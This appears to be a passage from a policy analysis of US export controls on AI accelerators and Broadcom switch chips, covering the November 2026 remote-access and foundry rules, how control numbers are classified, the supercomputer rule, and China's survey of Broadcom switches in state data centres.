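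In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained the worldwide licence requirement issued that January. Some parts of the rule had repeated or reinforced older guidance, and Morrison Foerster note that companies could not be sure whether those parts still applied.

The same licence requirement applies to custom accelerators and GPUs. Broadcom would need a licence to deliver a 3A090 accelerator to a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, just as Nvidia would.

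### What the November rule closed to chip designers

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 mainly covers rented computing, but it also changed the foundry rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text.

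For designers in certain countries, foundries and packaging companies can no longer use a transistor count to overcome the presumption and can rely only on the designer's statement. According to 이형두 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*, an article for the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, the change affects designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, Singapore, and the four other countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The US restricts the countries in the three groups, which include China, for reasons of national security, missile proliferation or an arms embargo.

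According to the article, BIS wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia, dividing a design into chips below the transistor limit and having a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. Small designers without approved status had been the main companies relying on the transistor counts, so the change also affects companies with no connection to China.

A Singaporean designer can still apply for approval, because the only designers excluded are those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, which includes China. Before November, a Chinese designer could have ordered a chip with, for example, 20 billion transistors from TSMC based on the transistor count alone. TSMC must now treat that chip as a 3A090.a product and apply for a licence, even if its true TPP is far below every threshold.

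This is stricter than anything Nvidia's GPUs face, because Nvidia is an approved designer. It also makes a partner such as Broadcom, Qualcomm or MediaTek more valuable to a Chinese company, provided that BIS accepts the partner as the chip's designer. The November change is aimed at Chinese companies that use foundries in third countries, so BIS may object to a partner that lends its name but does little of the design work.

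### Rented computing

A company that rents accelerators does not take possession of them. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought without a licence.

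The November rule narrows this considerably by placing a licence requirement on the chips, without declaring that renting is an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case.

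Crossing the threshold takes fewer chips than it seems. The table shows how many, based on Nvidia's and Google's published chip speeds.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Google TPU v5p | 7,344 | 1,634 |
| Google TPU v6e (Trillium) | 14,688 | 817 |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 36,912 | 326 |

The H100 figure equals about 95 eight-GPU servers. Google connects up to 9,216 Ironwood chips in a pod, so a Chinese customer would cross the threshold by renting less than 4% of a full pod. Companies train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips.

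Splitting the computing between sites may not keep it below the threshold, because BIS adds up data centres that are networked to share resources and work as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster. The rules also cover indirect supply through a middleman and controlled US chips inside foreign-made servers. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips arrive, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, then needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions".

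These rules apply to both TPUs and GPUs, but the requirement to know the end use may weigh more heavily on custom accelerators. Nvidia's chips often pass through server makers and resellers before they reach a data centre, and each of these companies can say it didn't know who would rent them. When Google ships TPUs to its own data centre abroad, it is both the exporter and the company renting them out.

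BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it doesn't see the same threat to national security in them. ByteDance has an obvious use for this exemption, since recommending videos is central to TikTok, but it would not cover training a chatbot. The same accelerators can often do both jobs, so a data centre that relies on the exemption would need some way of checking what its tenant runs. The exemption also doesn't cover buying chips, so ByteDance's subsidiaries abroad still need a licence to receive a 3A090 accelerator, even one that will only rank videos.

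Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the rule would reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asia's existing and new data centres (박지은, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준*).

The data-centre rule does not cover chips below the 3A090 thresholds. About 5,000 accelerators with a TPP of just under 2,400 would reach the rule's threshold for peak computing power, but a data centre that used only such chips could install 50,000 and rent them all to ByteDance without a licence under this rule.

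## Broadcom switch chips in Chinese data centres

Training a large model requires thousands of accelerators and a network that lets them work together. Broadcom supplies the switch chips for many such networks in China.

### Why large clusters depend on switches

In the usual method of training, groups of accelerators process different batches of data at the same time. Each group holds a copy of the model and calculates how to adjust its parameters. The groups must then average their adjustments before they start the next step.

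For a model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustments come to 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. If 64 accelerators share each copy of the model, each one holds about 5.5 gigabytes and sends roughly twice that during the averaging. This takes about 0.2 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits per second and 0.9 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second. Software can avoid some of the delay by calculating and sending at the same time, but one congested link can still slow the whole cluster.

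*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2024) reports that ByteDance trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs, using 55.2% of their theoretical peak speed. The network had three layers of switches built with Broadcom's Tomahawk 4, which carries 25.6 terabits per second. *Alibaba HPN* (Qian, Xi et al., 2024) describes an Alibaba network that connects about 15,000 GPUs with only two layers of switches, using chips that carry 51.2 terabits per second. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 and Nvidia's Spectrum-4 both have that speed, so the figure alone doesn't identify the supplier.

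Faster chips have more ports, so networks built from them need fewer layers. If every accelerator gets its full bandwidth, switches with *k* ports can connect up to *k*²/2 accelerators in two layers and *k*³/4 in three. Tomahawk 4 has 64 ports of 400 gigabits per second, so it can connect 2,048 accelerators in two layers, far fewer than ByteDance's 12,288. Switches with 128 ports can connect 8,192 in two layers, and Alibaba exceeded that limit by splitting each connection between two parallel networks. The table shows how many switch chips it takes to connect 8,192 accelerators at 400 gigabits per second each.

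| Switch chip | Terabits per second | 400-gigabit ports | Layers | Switch chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk 3 | 12.8 | 32 | 3 | 1,280 |
| Tomahawk 4 | 25.6 | 64 | 3 | 640 |
| Tomahawk 5 | 51.2 | 128 | 2 | 192 |

An operator can build the same cluster with older switch chips but needs several times as many, along with more cables and power.

### How the control list classifies switch chips

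Broadcom publishes export classifications through an online tool, *GoClass*, but warns that they are only its current interpretation of the rules. Its distributor Avnet also gives control numbers on its product pages. The number is 5A991.b.1 for the first Tomahawk chip (*BCM56960B1KFSBG*) and 5A991.c for Tomahawk 3 (*BCM56980B0KFSBG*) and an older Jericho chip (*BCM88680CA1KFSBG*). Newer chips in these families do the same job faster, so they probably have the same number unless they also encrypt data.

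ECCN 5A991 covers telecommunications equipment that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. An exporter needs a licence to send it to Iran or North Korea, for example, but generally not to China. The entry's data-speed threshold, in paragraph b.1, is very old and starts at a total of 90 megabits per second. Broadcom's first Tomahawk chip runs at 3.2 terabits per second, about 35,000 times that threshold.

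Switch chips do far too little arithmetic to fall under 3A090. A 51.2-terabit-per-second switch chip that performed one operation on every number passing through it would handle 3.2 trillion 16-bit numbers each second, giving it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 51 (3.2 × 16). The TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, because twice as many pass through. The 3A090 thresholds start at 1,600, so even a switch chip that adds up partial results for the accelerators, as some newer ones do, would be far below them.

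Paragraph 3A991.p, which BIS created in 2022 for chips below the 3A090 level, could fit a switch chip better. According to Arent Fox, one of its two alternative tests is a transfer rate of 150 gigabytes per second or more. The first Tomahawk transfers 800 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. However, 3A991.p covers only chips that the list doesn't specify elsewhere, and under a note in the telecommunications category, that category covers components specially designed for telecommunications equipment. Avnet's numbers are consistent with that reading. Both entries carry only anti-terrorism controls, so the choice between them usually makes no difference to a sale to China, but it does if the chip is going into a supercomputer.

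### The supercomputer rule

Since 2022 exporters have needed a licence for certain items that they know are for a supercomputer in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and 41,600 cubic feet holds about 400 racks.

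Many AI clusters meet this definition of a supercomputer. About 1,500 Nvidia H100s reach 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia cut the H20's 64-bit speed to almost nothing, but about 4,500 of them reach 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic. A very large cluster of custom accelerators might not legally be a supercomputer, because AI models mostly use 8-bit and 16-bit numbers and a designer can leave out most of the circuits for longer ones.

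The rule applies only to items with certain control numbers, which for chips are 3A001, 3A991, 4A994, 5A002, 5A004 and 5A992, according to the February 2025 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. The list does not include 5A991, so if Avnet's classifications are right, Broadcom can supply Tomahawk chips for a Chinese supercomputer without a licence under this rule, even though a note to the definition describes supercomputers as thousands of cores connected "with networking technology".

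The rule does cover some less powerful switch chips, so whether a chip is covered has little to do with how useful it is for AI. Avnet's *BCM56070A0IFSBG* lists a smaller Broadcom chip under 5A002.a.1, an entry for products that encrypt data. Encryption could also bring newer Jericho chips under the rule, since Broadcom has advertised built-in encryption for Jericho 4. Complete switches may be covered too, because they often encrypt the connections administrators use to manage them.

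When the rule applies, BIS's default is to refuse a licence. But it reviews applications case by case if a foreign product that needs no licence performs the same function, so a Chinese switch chip that could replace Broadcom's would improve Broadcom's chances of getting a licence.

### Listed and military buyers

The Entity List can restrict a sale of switch chips whatever their control number, but where the chips were made also matters. TSMC makes most of Broadcom's chips in Taiwan, and customers take ownership of many of them in Malaysia. US export rules don't automatically cover a foreign-made chip that never enters the United States, but BIS's foreign direct product rules extend US controls to some foreign-made items produced with American technology or equipment.

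In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended a rule of this kind to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, several of which it had listed because of their work on supercomputers. Huawei is subject to a similar rule. These buyers would very probably need a licence for a Tomahawk chip collected in Penang. For other listed companies, the need for a licence may depend on whether the chip passed through the United States.

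Listing a buyer also doesn't guarantee that it stops getting chips. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reported that Chinese research facilities were still acquiring advanced chips despite the restrictions. Switch chips would be at least as hard to track, because manufacturers build them into equipment that ordinary businesses also buy.

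BIS has separate rules for military buyers in China. One requires a licence for items on a special list. The August 2026 text of that list on CustomsMobile includes software for only a few kinds of 5A991 equipment, none of them under the paragraphs that Avnet gives for Tomahawk and Jericho. A stricter rule for military intelligence covers any item subject to US export rules.

### Data-transfer limits on accelerators

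BIS has limited how fast accelerators can exchange data in order to identify powerful accelerators, not to control networks. The original 3A090 test of October 2022 covered chips with both high arithmetic performance and a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 had exactly that rate. Nvidia lowered it to 400 for a Chinese version, the A800, and left the arithmetic unchanged. It then did the same with the H100, cutting its rate from 900 to 400 for the H800.

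In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the transfer-rate test, which brought both Chinese versions of Nvidia's chips under control because their computing performance exceeded the new thresholds. But the change also allowed Nvidia to give the H20, which computes more slowly, the H100's full transfer rate of 900 gigabytes per second. BIS made only what it called a conforming change to 3A991.p, the less restrictive entry with the 150-gigabyte-per-second test.

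Bandwidth limits returned in April 2025 through letters to individual companies, including the one that stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China without a licence. The Financial Times reported specific limits from a message that Intel sent to Chinese customers. A chip would need a licence if it had:

- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second,
- input and output bandwidth of at least 1,100 gigabytes per second, or
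- a combined total of at least 1,700 gigabytes per second.

Tomahawk 5 carries 6,400 gigabytes per second in each direction, so it would exceed the second limit several times over if BIS applied that limit to switch chips. But such a letter binds only the company that receives it, and the reported letters concerned accelerators.

### China's survey of Broadcom switches

China's government may restrict Broadcom's switch chips before the US does. On 23 September 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese authorities were surveying how widely state-controlled data centres used Broadcom switches. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees companies owned by the central government, was conducting the survey. Reuters summarised the story in *China surveys Broadcom switch use in state data centers, FT reports*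 (2026) but could not immediately verify it.

The survey reportedly made a preliminary finding that Broadcom could account for as much as 90% of the switches in use. That figure probably includes Chinese manufacturers' switches that contain Broadcom chips, since Broadcom mainly sells chips rather than complete switches. SASAC may respond with informal guidance telling state-run data centres to use fewer Broadcom chips. Reuters mentions no such guidance for private companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba.

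The Chinese government has already taken similar steps with accelerators. In November 2025 two sources told Reuters that new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025). Broadcom's switches have remained common in state-backed data centres where Nvidia's products are barred.

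Broadcom could lose a lot of business. Fortune (2026) reported that China was allocating about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) to build data centres over five years. Networking is only part of that cost, but a preference for Chinese suppliers could exclude Broadcom from much of the new construction, even if operators kept their existing switches.

### Would controlling switch chips work?

The argument for a US export control on switch chips is that large clusters can't work without fast switches, that China would struggle to replace Broadcom's, and that BIS could write a threshold that restricts AI clusters without affecting much else.

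Training has a well-established need for switches, and the existing controls increase it. Matching the peak arithmetic of 1,000 H100s takes about 6,700 H20s. With Tomahawk 4 chips and one 400-gigabit link per GPU, the H100 cluster needs about 47 switch chips in two layers, while the H20 cluster needs about 520 in three. A control on switch chips would therefore most affect companies that try to compensate for slower accelerators by buying more of them. It would matter less for running finished models, which operators can do on small groups of accelerators. Custom accelerators can also reduce the need for switches. Google, for example, connects its TPUs directly to their neighbours.

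It is less clear that China would struggle to replace Broadcom. Its 90% share shows that Chinese operators prefer its chips, but they may have alternatives. Huawei sells high-end switches in China. Centec, a chip designer in Suzhou, has reported developing a switch chip that carries up to 25.6 terabits per second, the same as the Tomahawk 4 chips in ByteDance's 12,288-GPU cluster. If such chips are reliable and available in quantity, a ban on Broadcom's chips would make clusters of that size more expensive but wouldn't prevent them.

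Making enough Chinese switch chips may be the harder problem, partly because of the US foundry rule. Tomahawk 5 is a 5-nanometre chip (Byrne, *Tomahawk 5 Switches At 51.2Tbps*). TSMC can make it without a licence by relying on a statement from Broadcom, an approved designer. It would need a licence to make a similar chip for a Chinese designer, even though the chip does almost no arithmetic. The US therefore restricts China's ability to make substitutes for Tomahawk more tightly than it restricts Tomahawk itself.

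BIS would find it difficult to set a workable bandwidth threshold, because ordinary cloud data centres use the same chips as AI clusters. Broadcom promoted Tomahawk 4 for large data centres generally. A limit at 51.2 terabits per second would restrict cloud companies' newest networks while leaving AI developers free to use more of the slower chips. A limit low enough to prevent that would cover equipment that has been in ordinary use for years. BIS could instead restrict chips designed for AI, such as Jericho3-AI. Byrne reports in *Broadcom Retargets Jericho at AI Clusters* that Broadcom removed features from this chip that matter little for large training systems. But customers could use a general-purpose Tomahawk instead.

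The US government considered a related idea two decades ago, when it was replacing its formula for computer performance. Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records that officials looked at alternatives that included interconnect bandwidth, but all of them raised problems of definition or required more proprietary data from manufacturers. The data objection is weaker for switch chips, because Broadcom advertises their total speed. Definitions would still need care because, for example, switch makers usually count traffic in one direction, while the 2022 accelerator test counted both.

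A control would also cost Broadcom an unknown share of its $11 billion in revenue from China. Beijing's campaign weakens this objection, since Broadcom may lose some of those sales anyway. The campaign also weakens the case for the control, because guaranteed orders from state data centres would help Chinese suppliers improve their chips. A US ban would give those suppliers private customers as well. For now, private companies, including the developers of some of China's largest models, can apparently still choose Broadcom.

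Adding 5A991 to the supercomputer rule would be a narrower option. It would cover Tomahawk and Jericho chips that an exporter knows are going into a very large cluster, and leave most other sales unaffected. Its weakness is that it depends on what the exporter knows, and Broadcom often sells to equipment makers that may not know where each switch will end up. The existing rule already lets the Bureau of Industry and Security act in a particular case without amending the list. It can notify a company that it needs a licence to send any item subject to US export rules to a particular buyer, if it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in a Chinese supercomputer.
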